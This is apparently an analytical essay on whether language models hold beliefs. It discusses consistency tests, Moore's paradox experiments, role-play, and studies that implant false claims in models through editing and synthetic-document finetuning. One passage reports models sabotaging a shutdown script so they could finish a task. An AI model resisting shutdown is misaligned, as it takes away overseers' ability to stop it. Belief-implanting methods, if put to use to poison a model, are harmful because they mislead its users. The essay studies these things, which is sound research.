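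Each ratio compares the explanation that the model holds the belief with only one other explanation. Consistent answers to five new questions may make memorisation very unlikely without counting at all against the possibility that the model is playing a part.

### Memorised consequences

Famous facts are poor material for a consistency test because a model could have learned each of their consequences separately, much as Block's look-up machine stores each reply. For example, travel guides, school newsletters and visitors' reviews may all have discussed how a well-known museum's closing day affects their readers. A model that had memorized these remarks should do well on consequences that people have written down and badly on others. If the museum changed its hours, correcting one of the model's answers would not change the others.

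A tester can look for consequences that nobody is likely to have written about, or implant a false fact, since ordinary training text won't spell out what would follow from it. But testers can't easily tell how new a question has to be. *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) points out that changing the names in a familiar puzzle may not make it new enough, and that developers rarely publish their training data. A tester who changes only the date in a standard question about school visits may think her case belongs in the second row of the table when it belongs in the first.

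In at least one kind of case, the most capable models seem unlikely to have memorised each answer separately. In Smolin and Wilder's experiment, these models gave largely consistent answers about whether Jamie was the werewolf in one particular game, and their training text is very unlikely to have contained all sixteen answers.

A representationalist would deny that a model with only separately stored answers has the belief, just as she denies that Block's machine has it. A dispositionalist would usually agree, because the model would have no stored answers once the conversation moved beyond the text, and so would lack most of the dispositions that go with the belief.

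### A recalled rule

Many museums close on Mondays. A model that has learned this could get all eight museum items right with no information about this museum, and further questions about Mondays would not reveal this. The tester would do better to ask about a museum that opens on Mondays and closes on Thursdays.

A model can rely on a rule like this and still have a belief. Someone who has never looked up their dentist's hours may well believe that the practice is closed on Christmas Day, because dental practices usually are. If the model applies the rule to this museum, and drops the conclusion when it reads a notice to the contrary, it has the belief, but on fairly weak evidence.

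A model can also follow a rule instead of using the ability that the tester hoped to find, and a recent study of Moore's paradox suggests that this happens. The sentence "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" could easily be true, since it often rains without a given person knowing, yet nobody can sensibly assert it. G. E. Moore drew attention to such sentences in 1942. The usual explanation is that asserting something presents the speaker as believing it, so the second half of the sentence denies what the first half conveyed. Someone who merely reads the first half aloud from a worksheet doesn't present herself as believing it, so she can add that she doesn't.

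Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, tried such sentences on eleven open-weight models from the Qwen3.5, K2-Horizon and Gemma 4 families, and on Claude Haiku 5.5. They ran each model with and without written reasoning. They told the model that someone called Robin had sincerely said, for example, "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that", and asked whether this made sense. For each of 200 propositions, they also tried a harmless ending ("but that's okay") and a contradictory one ("but it isn't").

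Overall, the models accepted Moore's sentences less often than the harmless ones and more often than the contradictions, which is how people rank them. Rewording a sentence, or inserting other material between its halves, generally did not make the models accept it more often, so they had not just memorised particular strings of words as bad.

The researchers then put the same sentence in a scene where a teacher asks each pupil to read out the line on a worksheet and add a comment. Robin's line is "The side gate is closed", and she says, "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that." The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often the models accepted a sentence in this classroom than when Robin simply asserted it.

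| Sentence | With reasoning | Without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Moore's sentence, with the first half read from the worksheet | +53 | +40 |
| The harmless sentence | +6 | +15 |
| "It's my turn, but I don't believe that", which is not on the worksheet | −4 | +10 |

Most of the models were therefore responding to whether Robin was asserting or reading, and not just to the classroom.

It would be natural to conclude that the models work out what a speaker in Robin's position could sensibly say. Zheng and colleagues tested this by questioning each model from two sides. They described twelve situations, which differed in the facts, in Robin's evidence and beliefs, and in what she was doing. For each one the model rated how likely she was to say that the gate is closed, that it isn't, that she doesn't know, or Moore's sentence. In separate prompts, the model read one of these remarks and rated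 how likely it was that Robin was in each situation. If a listener interprets a remark by thinking about the speaker, the two sets of ratings should fit this formula:

Pr(situation, given the remark) ∝ Pr(situation) × Pr(remark, given the situation)

Where Robin would never make the remark, the last factor is zero. The listener should then rule the situation out, however common it is.

Most of the models did not do this consistently. In one situation, Robin has checked the gate and it looked closed, but a feeling makes her believe it is open. Zheng and colleagues compare her to a visitor who has seen the inspection results for a glass skywalk and still expects it to give way. As speakers, most of the Qwen models, all the Gemma models and Haiku had Robin say that the gate is not closed, and ruled out Moore's sentence. Their answers followed the norm that people should assert only what they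 believe, even against their own evidence. As listeners, the same models treated Moore's sentence as something Robin might well have said.

Without reasoning, the models accepted 2 to 34 per cent of the situations that their own answers as speakers had excluded, depending on the family. With reasoning, they accepted 27 to 58 per cent. Only three models matched in every situation without reasoning, and only one did with reasoning.

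The researchers also used another language model to sort 1,741 pieces of written reasoning about Moore's sentence. When the sentence came without context, 70 per cent of the pieces showed a model rejecting it by citing a rule, either by naming Moore's paradox or by stating that sincere assertion implies belief. When the context made the sentence acceptable, the models usually accepted it by reinterpreting it, for example as a report of what Robin's notes said. The models never reasoned from Robin's evidence and belief to what she was entitled to assert. In the misleading-feeling case, Haiku mentioned the rule every time and rejected the sentence about half the time, although a speaker in that position could sensibly say it. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models have learned the paradox as a fact about sentences rather than as a requirement on speakers.

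The mismatch between speaking and listening is better evidence for this than the written reasoning, which the researchers warn may not reflect how a model reached its answer. They compared each model's answers with one another and not with people's, and people may be inconsistent here too. Eleven of the twelve models are also fairly small, and larger ones may behave differently. Still, the experiment is a good example of how to separate two explanations. Thinking about the speaker and recalling a rule predict roughly the same answers about the worksheet, so those answers hardly favour either explanation. The two make different predictions about the paired questions, and most of the models' answers to those fit a recalled rule.

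The result counts against the idea that the models' verdicts on Robin came from thinking about Robin. It doesn't show that the models lack beliefs about assertion, since a model that states that sincere assertion implies belief, and applies this to the right cases, arguably believes it.

### Reasoning at the time of answering

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. A model with no settled view about the museum might write that small museums often close on Mondays, so this one probably does too, and then answer every later question to match. Its answers would be consistent because they all drew on the same text.

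If this is the explanation, answers that follow the same piece of reasoning should agree more closely than answers from fresh conversations. Smolin and Wilder found this for the two models they examined. They had deliberately not asked the models to settle on a number while reasoning, so the models were not simply copying a figure from their reasoning. A tester can also switch off the written reasoning, if the system allows it, and check whether the answers remain consistent. Reasoning does not always improve consistency. In the Moore's paradox study, it made mismatches more frequent.

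People can come to believe something by working it out on the spot. A woman who spends an hour calculating her tax bill believes the figure she reaches, though she had no idea of it when she started. Likewise, a model may believe something only while its reasoning remains in the conversation. Consistency produced this way rules out only the claim that the model had the belief before it started to write.

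### Playing a character

In *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023), Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds describe a chatbot as a simulator that plays characters. On their account, the chatbot has no beliefs of its own, but a character can appear to have them if the chatbot plays it convincingly enough. A developer who begins the museum model's prompt with "You are an experienced local guide" has given it a character to play.

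Testers can do the same by accident. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) warns that language models readily treat a description of a situation as an instruction to role-play. If a tester mentions a sign on the museum door, consistent answers may show only that the model is role-playing.

New questions do little to rule out the possibility that a model is only playing a believer, because a model that does this well can answer new questions too. Suppose the tester thinks that a model without the belief has probably memorised its answers, but allows a 10 per cent chance that it is playing a believer perfectly. The probability that a model without the belief answers five new questions correctly is then 0.9 × 0.002 + 0.1 × 0.59, or about 0.06. The likelihood ratio falls from 243 to about 10. It can never rise above 10, however many questions the tester adds, because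 a model playing a believer perfectly would answer them correctly as often as a believer would.

Changing the context can help her detect role-play. An actor who plays a flat-earther on stage will still book a flight around the world. If the model is only playing a role, its answers should change when she removes the guide from the prompt, asks what is actually true, or gives it an unrelated task in which the closing day happens to matter.

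If a model's answers stay the same whatever a tester changes, it becomes hard to say what calling them "acting" adds. Shanahan and his colleagues similarly concede that when role-play has real effects, for instance through email, the distinction between acting for oneself and merely playing someone who does so "starts to look a little moot". *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* adopts Dennett's predictive standard for belief. By that standard, role-play rules out a belief only if the model behaves differently outside the role. One could also attribute the belief to the character instead of the model, which would mean treating personas as separate believers.

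### Rewards for consistency

People who rank a model's replies probably mark it down for contradicting itself, and developers could reward consistency directly. A model might then learn to agree with whatever it has already said. If its first answer wrongly gave Tuesday as the closing day, it would repeat that as steadily as a correct answer. A tester can check for this by planting the wrong day early in the conversation and then showing the model a photograph of the sign on the door, which gives the correct one. A model that believes what it says about the closing day should change its answer, while one that only keeps to its earlier answers should still say Tuesday.

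Mancoridis and Hitzig found that models made consistent clinical mistakes. This doesn't show that the models lacked beliefs, because a false belief would produce consistent mistakes.

Rewarding a model for consistency doesn't rule out belief either. Parents and teachers correct children who contradict themselves, and we still think the children have opinions. It matters whether the model learned to connect its answers to one another and to the evidence, or only to avoid contradicting the text in its context.

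### Shanahan's case against belief

A more general objection is based on what a language model does. In an example from *Talking About Large Language Models* (Shanahan, 2022), Alice asks Bob which country is south of Rwanda, and he says he thinks it's Burundi. She then asks BOT, an imaginary question-answering system built on a language model, and gets the same answer. Bob wants to tell Alice something and could check his answer by looking it up, asking somebody or going to see, while the model inside BOT only produces words that are likely to come next.

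Shanahan compares a model's answers to three prompts. It supplies "Neil Armstrong" for the first person to walk on the Moon, "the Shire" for where Frodo Baggins went after the destruction of the ring, and "little star" after "Twinkle, twinkle". People treat the first answer as a fact about the world and the second as a fact about a novel, while the third is just the words of a rhyme. Shanahan argues that the model's own operation doesn't reflect these differences. Knowing that "little" usually follows "Twinkle, twinkle" isn't knowing that something is true, because "twinkle twinkle little" isn't a claim. He thinks that knowing which word follows "The country to the south of Rwanda is" likewise isn't knowing where Burundi is, and that treating it as such is the same kind of mistake.

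He treats reasoning similarly. He suggests that a model that correctly concludes that Socrates is mortal has imitated well-formed arguments in its training text or prompt. He contrasts this with a theorem prover, a program whose steps follow the rules of logic by design. He writes that to trust a language model's reasoning fully, we would have to find a mechanism inside it that follows logic in the same way.

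The nursery rhyme shows only that some likely continuations express no knowledge. A child can recite the rhyme and also tell us where her school is, using the same voice and memory for both. Consistency tests can also separate the rhyme from statements about real and fictional places. A consistent model can work out which way to drive from Rwanda to reach Burundi and can warn a tourist that she cannot book a room in the Shire, whereas "twinkle twinkle little" has no such consequences to work out.

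Shanahan also sets a harder requirement, that a system can have beliefs about our shared world only if it can revise its beliefs in light of evidence from that world. An encyclopedia contains plenty of knowledge but has no beliefs. By this standard, a text-only chatbot could answer every museum question consistently and still have no beliefs about our shared world.

In his later clarification, Shanahan wrote that he had not meant to argue that a system which predicts words cannot have beliefs, and that he wished he had worded some sentences more carefully. He thinks the word "belief" belongs in situations like one where somebody asks whether a pot is full and somebody else walks over, looks in and reports back. Systems that can take in images, fetch web pages or move a robot come closer to this, so the word suits them better. A model that reads a museum's website before booking a taxi, and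 changes the booking when the museum's hours change, would already meet part of his requirement. Testers can check for this only if they let the model encounter evidence.

### Predicting words and having beliefs

Developers train a language model to predict tokens at every stage of training, even when they fine-tune it to answer questions. Hattiangadi and Schoubye conclude from this that if the model has any beliefs, they are about which tokens go together and not about museums. They add that the model picks each token partly at random, to a degree set by a number called the temperature, so it can give inconsistent answers to the same question. A person also chooses words, but normally from among different ways of expressing the same belief.

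Experiments can show how much the randomness matters. Smolin and Wilder set the temperature at 1, above the 0.7 or 0.8 that Hattiangadi and Schoubye mention as giving the best results, and most of what the capable models did could still be predicted from a single number. In those models, at least, the random choices seem to have mostly affected the wording rather than the opinion.

Grzankowski and colleagues reply to the argument from training that an explanation can debunk belief only if it is both incompatible with the explanation in terms of belief and better than it. They doubt that "it only predicts the next token" is incompatible with belief, just as facts about neurons don't rule out explaining people's actions by their beliefs. Predicting what comes after "2 + 2 =" is an arithmetic problem, and a model may have learned some arithmetic to solve it.

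They also argue that the explanation is uninformative because it applies to every output a model could produce, just as "matter in motion" applies to everything people do. This is a serious weakness in a rival explanation, because it leaves the denominator of the likelihood ratio unspecified. Training on next tokens doesn't by itself make five right answers to new questions either likely or unlikely. The claim that a model matches superficial patterns does imply that the model will fail when the patterns change, but it is a separate claim and needs its own evidence.

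Sceptics have offered such evidence. Grzankowski and colleagues compare their argument to a student who does well on her tutor's arithmetic tests but no better than chance on anyone else's, so the tutor suspects that she has memorised the answers. Language models have failed in similar ways. In an old riddle, a father dies in a car crash and the surgeon says of the injured son, "that boy is my son"; the expected answer is that the surgeon is his mother. In 2024, users found that models still gave this answer to versions in which the mother had died.

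Grzankowski and colleagues respond that people make comparable mistakes. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many people say two, although the Ark was Noah's. Other failures have little to do with understanding. Models have miscounted the letter *r* in "strawberry" because they receive the word as a few tokens rather than as separate letters. A person or model can therefore have an ability and still fail to show it on a given occasion.

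A few failures don't refute an attribution of belief, but a tester who explains them away must also give less weight to the successes. If believers often fail for incidental reasons, then a believer's chance of a right answer is lower than 0.9. Suppose it is 0.6, and a non-believer's chance is 0.3. Five right answers to new, independent questions then give a likelihood ratio of 32 in favor of belief, instead of the 243 they would give at 0.9.

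Some sceptics argue that models lack the right kind of history. Emily Bender and colleagues wrote in 2021 that a language model's text has no communicative intent behind it, because its training never involved sharing thoughts with a listener. Grzankowski and colleagues answer that a model may learn to represent what people want when developers train it on human preferences, and that nobody has established which history is necessary. Shanahan's requirement remains, since it concerns what a system can do now and not how it came about. He imagines raters who train a model from scratch over geological ages by approving random strings of tokens that happen to make sense. The result would be much like an ordinary language model, and he concludes that the finished product matters more than the process.

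Grzankowski and colleagues go on to defend what they call modest inflationism. They take people's readiness to attribute beliefs to chatbots as evidence that the ordinary concept of belief applies, though later findings could overturn that evidence. They would attribute only undemanding states, such as belief in roughly Fodor's representationalist sense. This position is reasonable, but popular opinion adds very little support for it. As they acknowledge, even ELIZA can fool people. And users can't tell from how easy a particular model is to talk to whether it has an inner state with the content that this museum is closed on Mondays.

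## Whether implanted facts carry their consequences

Researchers can implant the false claim that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. If the model then budgets for ovens that wear out sooner, it is unlikely to have memorised that answer, because hardly anyone has written about what would follow from the claim. Researchers can also ask the same questions before and after implanting the claim. The model already had its knowledge of ovens and budgets, so that knowledge cannot explain a change in its answers.

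This advantage disappears if the researchers implant the consequences along with the claim, and the most successful method makes that hard to avoid.

### Moving the Eiffel Tower

Kevin Meng and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, changed a small set of weights in the language model GPT-J so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. They wanted the model to use the new fact in many contexts, as someone who knows a fact can, rather than only repeat it. The edited model seemed to do this when it wrote, for instance, that the tower stood across from St Peter's Basilica.

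They called the method rank-one model editing. A layer of the network multiplies an incoming vector by a matrix of weights, *W*. Let *k* be the vector that stands for the Eiffel Tower at that point, and *v* the output that leads the model to say "Rome". In its simplest form, the edit replaces *W* with

*W*′ = *W* + (*v* − *Wk*)*k*ᵀ ÷ (*k*ᵀ*k*)

The new matrix maps *k* to *v* and leaves the output unchanged for any vector at right angles to *k*. Meng and colleagues' full version also uses statistics about typical inputs so that the edit disturbs other facts less.

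In *But is it really in Rome?*, Jacques Thibodeau tested the edit in reverse, mostly on GPT-2, an older model. When his prompt started from Rome instead of the tower, the model produced text about the Colosseum. This follows from the formula, because text about Rome does not produce the vector *k* that triggers the new output. Thibodeau concluded that he would need a second edit to add the fact that the tower in Rome is called the Eiffel Tower. A person who heard that the tower was in Rome would understand both facts.

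Roi Cohen and colleagues (2023) turned such checks into RippleEdits, a benchmark of 5,000 edits. If a model learns that Jack Depp is Johnny Depp's son, it should also conclude that he is Lily-Rose Depp's brother. The editing methods of the time often failed to carry over consequences like this, and stating the new fact in the prompt worked better. *Long-form evaluation of model editing* found very little relationship between edited models' results on longer texts and their scores on the older short-answer tests.

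Ordinary training can leave the same gap. Lukas Berglund and colleagues (2023) trained models on invented statements of the form "A is B" and found that the models could not then produce A when given B, a failure they called the reversal curse. GPT-4 correctly answered questions like "Who is Tom Cruise's mother?" 79 per cent of the time, but only 33 per cent of the time when given the parent and asked for the child. Models could easily reverse a statement in the prompt, so they had trouble retrieving the fact, not reasoning from it. Elga and Rayo's Jack has a similar problem, since he can say where Beatrice Ogden lives but not who lives in 23-H. A failed reverse question is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks a belief.

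### What ought to follow from a false claim?

Peter Hase and colleagues (2024) argued that the right consequences of an edit are often undetermined. If the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, perhaps someone moved it there, or perhaps Gustave Eiffel's company built it there. Old photographs of it in Paris are genuine if it was moved, but fake if it was built in Rome. The edit doesn't specify which happened, so a tester has no basis for marking an answer about the photographs wrong.

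The claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law raises the same difficulty, and here the conflict can be calculated. Jupiter is about 5.2 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is. For circular orbits under an inverse square law, the length of a planet's year is proportional to its distance from the Sun to the power of 1.5, so Jupiter's year should last about 11.9 Earth years, which is what astronomers observe. Under an inverse cube law, it is proportional to the square of the distance, so Jupiter's year should last about 27 Earth years. Someone who believed the false law would have to reject the observed year, reject the distance, or suppose that something besides gravity acts on Jupiter. Each choice has further consequences, and logic alone doesn't favour any of them.

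Hase and colleagues responded by building an artificial setting in which they could calculate how an ideal reasoner would revise its beliefs, and comparing a language model with that reasoner. Slocum and colleagues instead settled the open questions in their descriptions of worlds where the false claims are true. Testers can check a model's answers against these descriptions, but the descriptions already include many of the consequences.

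### Twenty-four false claims and three ways to implant them

Slocum and colleagues implanted 24 claims in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time, and sorted them by how plausible the model should find them. A model's knowledge cutoff is the date its training text ends.

| Class | Number of claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Egregious | 9 | Gravity follows an inverse cube law |
| Subtle | 5 | Roman concrete absorbs methane from the air and seals its own cracks |
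| Before the cutoff | 5 | Kansas voters approved an amendment in 2022 that removed abortion rights |
| After the cutoff | 5 | The United States dropped its April 2025 tariff plan within days |

The cake claim counted as egregious partly because it included not just the temperature but also professional bakers using frozen butter and a quarter cup of vanilla extract.

The simplest way to implant a claim was prompting. Another language model, Claude, wrote 20 persuasive system prompts (instructions placed before a conversation), and the researchers used the one that worked best on a separate test.

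The researchers used AlphaEdit, which was developed from the Eiffel Tower method, for mechanistic editing. It restricts each edit so that one layer's outputs stay the same for a large sample of Wikipedia text. They had to cut each description into single sentences. A short sentence such as "the amendment passed by 52–48 per cent" gave the model too little to connect it with the rest of the story, while a longer one made the edit imprecise. AlphaEdit also seems badly suited to claims that should change many other answers, because it is designed to leave everything else unchanged.

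Synthetic document finetuning works more like a model's original training. A language model writes many documents, including news articles, textbooks and academic papers, set in a world where the claim is true. Slocum and colleagues generated 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each for every claim, and trained the target model on them together with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

They chart the rates for each method and describe the differences in words:

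| Test | Prompting | AlphaEdit | Synthetic documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practical tasks, such as writing code | High, except on egregious claims | Low | High, except on egregious claims |
| Indirect consequences and rough estimates | Model uses the claim | Model mostly fails to use it | Model uses the claim |
| Instruction to answer by what it really believes | Large drop | Poor | Slight drop |
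| Four-turn debate against another model | Model often abandons the claim | Poor | Model mostly keeps it, less so if egregious |

The document-trained models drew some inferences that were quite remote from the claims they were trained on. For example, the gravity claim affected estimates of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. One model, trained on the claim that bakers use 450°F, described 350°F as common advice in its reasoning but still answered 450°F.

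More plausible claims generally took hold better. On most measures, the probability that the unedited model gave to the false answer accounted for roughly 60 per cent of the variation in how well a claim took hold. A holist would expect something like this, since the inverse cube law conflicts with far more of what the model has learned than the Kansas result does. But the difference could also arise because a great deal of training text states the inverse square law directly, and the experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

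The claims about events after the model's training cutoff are the least informative. The researchers chose surprising real events, so the model found the false versions plausible before anyone implanted them.

### Prompted models pass, then give the claim up

Prompted models did well on tasks, consequences and estimates, nearly as well as models trained on documents, but the Kansas claim shows a difference that those tests missed. With the false result in its prompt, the model answered that the amendment had passed. When the researchers told it that it had just been finetuned on something false and should say what it actually believed, it answered that voters had defeated the amendment. In another test, the researchers attributed the model's own earlier answer to a different model and asked it to find the error. It answered that the amendment had been defeated, with 59 per cent against. The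 document-trained model kept to the false result in both tests.

*How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief in your LLM?*, a post about an earlier study of synthetic documents, argues that a test for belief gives a false positive when a model that has only been prompted scores high on it. By that reasoning, Slocum and colleagues' questions about consequences also give false positives.

This may seem circular, because people also drop claims they did believe. A visitor may believe a guide who says the museum is closed on Mondays, then stop believing it on learning that the guide is unreliable. But the prompted model is more like an actor who knows he isn't the character he plays. The challenge contained no information about Kansas, and the model still produced the correct result, so it already had that information while it was answering as if the amendment had passed.

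A control supports this comparison. Slocum and colleagues told a model to pretend that a claim was true. It did well on direct questions but poorly when told to scrutinise its reasoning. In situations where a wrong answer would cause real harm, the pretending model used subtle claims and claims about past events much less than the document-trained model did. Asking only about a claim's consequences may not expose such a pretence.

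A believer should respond to good evidence, so holding on to a claim under pressure isn't enough for belief. The document-trained models often responded to real contradictions with a vague remark about the need for nuance. They moved much further from the false claim when a simulated web search returned a detailed account of the truth. But for most classes of claim, a search result that supported the false claim moved the unedited model about as far toward it. The models therefore responded to evidence but were not good at judging it.

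Longer reasoning made little difference. The researchers repeated the direct questions with six of the claims implanted in Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason before answering, and let it write up to 1,200 tokens of reasoning. The model changed its position while reasoning in at most 10 per cent of cases, even when they urged it to look for contradictions.

### A law that the model uses and rejects

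The model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems. But when the researchers showed it a text that stated the law and asked what was false, it picked out the law.

The question includes the statement that a model with some false beliefs wrote the text, but this doesn't by itself force a model to reject an implanted claim. The model trained on the Kansas claim received the same kind of question, and it objected only to a detail about the abortion ban that followed the vote, then repeated that the amendment had passed. The gravity model had therefore evidently kept the information that the inverse cube law is wrong.

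The model used the implanted false law when solving physics problems but rejected it when asked for criticism. Testers who used only one of these tasks would therefore have reached opposite conclusions about whether the model believed the law, depending on which task they chose. Fragmentation can accommodate both results by treating solving problems and checking texts as different kinds of occasion.

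Slocum and colleagues trained ordinary truth probes on general knowledge and applied them to the implanted claims. Except for the most egregious claims, the probes mostly classified the false claims as true and the corresponding truths as false, whether the claims had been implanted by prompting or by training on documents. So an ordinary truth probe can classify a false claim as true even when a prompted model will soon give it up.

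They then tried a harder test on a smaller model implanted with 20 false claims and 20 true ones. They trained probes specifically to separate implanted falsehoods from truths, and tested each probe on a subject left out of its training data. The probes caught most of the false claims, but missed all of the document-implanted ones about events after the cutoff and three of the five about earlier events.

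A probe may flag a claim for reasons other than the model's disbelief. The researchers found that one such probe relied partly on features for hypothetical scenarios and for how normal something is. The synthetic documents used words such as "surprising" far more often than ordinary web pages do, which could have given the probe a cue unrelated to truth.

### Were the consequences taught?

The descriptions on which the documents are based contain supporting evidence and possible implications as well as the claim itself. One description presents the subtle claim that traders unconsciously favour prices that fit Fibonacci ratios. It credits the discovery to a Dr Elena Marconi and mentions brain scans at Stanford, a study of 14 million trades, and a hedge fund whose predictions improved by 23 per cent.

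In one of the tests of consequences, a user asked whether a finance degree should include more psychology. The document-trained model said it should and gave five reasons. Four repeated details from the description: Marconi's discovery, the brain scans, the hedge fund and the 14 million trades. The recommendation isn't in the description, so the model did apply the claim to a new question. But the inference was simple, and the prompted model made it in almost the same words.

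The scoring encourages this kind of answer. Slocum and colleagues told the judge grading the rough estimates to count a response as fitting the false claim only if it contained specific details of that claim. If a model set a bakery's maintenance budget too high because it assumed hotter ovens, but never mentioned the temperature, the judge was to call the answer ambiguous. This rule sensibly prevents a lucky guess from counting as a pass. But the test therefore measures whether a model mentions the claim while estimating, and it can miss a belief that affects the estimate without being mentioned.

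Training on thousands of documents about one subject makes a model bring that subject up too often. For example, when a user asked what to consider when choosing a career in healthcare policy, a model with an implanted claim about the drug Relyvrio mentioned the drug. The researchers reduced this effect by adding ordinary web pages to the training data and starting each synthetic document with a marker, but their final models still mentioned the implanted subjects somewhat more than the original model did. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports that such remedies also affect how strongly a model appears to believe the false claim. Models may therefore pass some indirect questions because they bring up the subject too readily, rather than because they infer the answer from the implanted claim.

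Two of Slocum and colleagues' results count against the simplest version of this worry. First, they trained some models on 40,000 paraphrases of the description instead of varied documents. These models read the same stated implications and did about as well on direct questions, but they did much worse on the indirect tests, so copying from the description is not enough to pass those tests. Second, they trained models only on English documents. The claims held up equally well when they questioned these models in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean, so the models had learned more than a set of English sentences.

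Neither result settles the matter, because varied documents probably state more consequences than paraphrases do. A textbook chapter set in a world of hot ovens may well discuss burns, insulation and repair bills. The benefit of variety could therefore come from covering more of the claim's consequences, though the researchers take it as a sign that the claim has become part of the model's wider knowledge.

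A stricter experiment would hold some consequences back. Researchers could list a hundred consequences of the cake claim, remove every trace of fifty of them from the documents, and test all hundred. Let *a* be the trained model's pass rate on the consequences it has read about and *b* its rate on those they removed. If the unedited model passes at the same rate, *c*, on both halves, the share of the improvement that carries over to untaught consequences is

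(*b* − *c*) ÷ (*a* − *c*)

With hypothetical rates of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, the share is (0.6 − 0.1) ÷ (0.9 − 0.1), or about 63 per cent. A model that had learned only what the documents stated would score close to zero. Removing the consequences from the documents would be hard, since a document can hint at a consequence without stating it.

### One sentence instead of thousands of documents

Sutradhar and Roger come close to such an experiment with their model, a small Qwen3-8B that acts on claims in a marked field of its prompt. They trained it on documents about roughly a thousand false facts, but none about the facts they tested, so the training didn't teach it the consequences of the tested facts.

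One of the false facts tested was that New York City is the capital of Canada and lies in the Himalayas. One question about its consequences was which city someone should visit to see the highest national capital in North America, and a rough-estimate question was how far above sea level Canada's capital is. For comparison, Sutradhar and Roger trained 25 separate models, each on 10,000 documents about a single fact. On both kinds of question, the model with one sentence in its prompt used the false fact nearly as often as the trained models did, except when the fact was about an event after the cutoff. It tended to attribute those facts to its prompt.

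This makes it more likely that models trained on documents also work out consequences for themselves, but it doesn't show that they do. A statement in the prompt is available at every step, whereas a trained model has to retrieve the claim from its weights. As the reversal curse shows, a model may draw an inference from a statement in its prompt but fail to draw it when it learned the statement in training.

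The model's apparent beliefs were also less firm. When Sutradhar and Roger asked the model whether it was sure, then told it that authoritative references contradicted it, it backed down more often than the models trained on a single fact did. A reasonable person might also back down after hearing about the references, so this is weaker evidence against belief than the prompted Llama model's sudden recall of the Kansas result.

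Sutradhar and Roger's score leaves out responses that cite the prompt, but people often name a source for things they believe. Someone who says "according to the notice, it's closed on Mondays" may be quite convinced that it is. Sutradhar and Roger then rewarded the model for using the fact without mentioning its source, and they acknowledge that the model may have learned only to omit the source.

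For this reason they also used the Jacobian lens, a technique that translates activations in the middle of the network into the words they push the model towards. They counted words such as "false" and "incorrect". These words were prominent in the original model when the prompt contained a false fact, but in the trained model they were about as rare as when it recalled something true, even before the extra training that discouraged it from mentioning the prompt. This counts against the suspicion that the model represents the fact as false while acting on it. The absence of a few words is limited evidence, though, since a model could represent a claim as a supposition without representing it as false.

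Training on documents may also make a model more likely to accept inventions of any kind, and this might be why it accepts the consequences of hot ovens. In their last comparison, Sutradhar and Roger measured how well models could tell 24 real things from 24 fictional ones, using a test that Peter Nutter and colleagues devised in 2026. The fictional ones included famous examples, such as Hogwarts, and new inventions, such as a mineral called orrenite. The models trained on documents about a single false fact lost the original model's ability to tell real from fictional, while the model that read facts from its prompt kept most of it. Researchers who implant a claim should therefore also ask the model about unrelated things that do not exist.

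## What inconsistent answers show

Suppose the museum model tells one visitor that the museum is closed on Mondays and, in a separate conversation, tells another to come on Monday morning. The model may have no belief about the opening hours, but the contradiction alone doesn't show this, because people who contradict themselves usually have beliefs about the subject. A failed consistency test has at least five possible explanations, and they lead to different predictions about what the model will do next.

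| Reading | What happened | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| No belief | The model had no settled view when it gave either answer | Its answers to one question vary between fresh conversations and follow irrelevant changes of wording |
| A partial belief | It thinks the museum is probably closed | It gives a similar middling probability each time, and bets on closure only at good odds |
| A belief not brought to bear | It had the closing day stored but did not use it | It corrects itself after a reminder to check the opening hours that does not name the day |
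| A changed belief | Evidence or argument persuaded it between the two answers | Its later answers about school classes and taxis change as well |
| Two believers | Different believers gave the two answers | Answers agree within each conversation or character and conflict only between them |

The reminder needs a control, because a model that backs down whenever anyone questions it would also withdraw a good suggestion. The tester can give the same reminder after the model has proposed a Thursday visit. If the model withdraws the Monday suggestion but keeps the Thursday one, it already had the information when it suggested Monday.

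Telling a partial belief from no belief is harder. Suppose a model thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that the museum is closed. Asked whether it is closed, the model has to answer yes or no, and says yes 70 per cent of the time. Answers from two fresh conversations will then conflict 42 per cent of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3), although the model's opinion never changes. If it may answer in its own words, it should say "probably" every time. A model whose stated probabilities vary as much as its yes-or-no answers doesn't have even a weak opinion.

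### Conflicts that are only apparent

*An Investigation of Model Coherence* (Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons why even a perfectly coherent model might vary its answers. The model may interpret an ambiguous question differently each time, or it may be indifferent between the options but still have to name one. The paper cites a study in which models often sabotaged a script that would have shut them down before they finished a task. In a later test, the sabotage mostly stopped once the prompt made clear that allowing the shutdown took priority.

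To exclude both causes, Graham and colleagues wrote 175 short, clear questions that either had high stakes or had an obviously desirable answer. They asked a model each question 20 times, and another language model grouped the answers into positions, separating answers that no single agent could sincerely hold together. On their scale, 20 compatible answers count as one position and an even split between two counts as two. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic averaged about 1.06 positions per question. They took a single position all 20 times on 71 to 94 per cent of the questions, depending on the model.

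Models finetuned on one narrow kind of text were much less consistent. When asked who it was, GPT-4.1 gave compatible answers every time, but a version trained to write insecure code gave five incompatible identities. Two of these finetuned models also lost 16 and 20 points on a test of school mathematics, so general damage may explain some of their inconsistency. The good scores are weaker evidence than they look, because Graham and colleagues chose questions that would reveal only glaring contradictions.

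### Updates and bets

Researchers were measuring inconsistency well before current models. In 2021, Peter Hase and colleagues tested whether models' answers stayed the same when questions were reworded and were logically consistent with each other. They concluded that the models had belief-like qualities only to a limited extent. BeliefBank, a system from the same year, recorded a model's answers and revised those that conflicted, so its consistency was a property of the whole system and not of the model alone. Betz and Richardson (2023), in *Probabilistic coherence, logical consistency, and Bayesian learning*, trained small models on an artificial language whose sentences describe only how two things are ordered. These models were inconsistent at first but became more coherent after further training on texts they had generated themselves.

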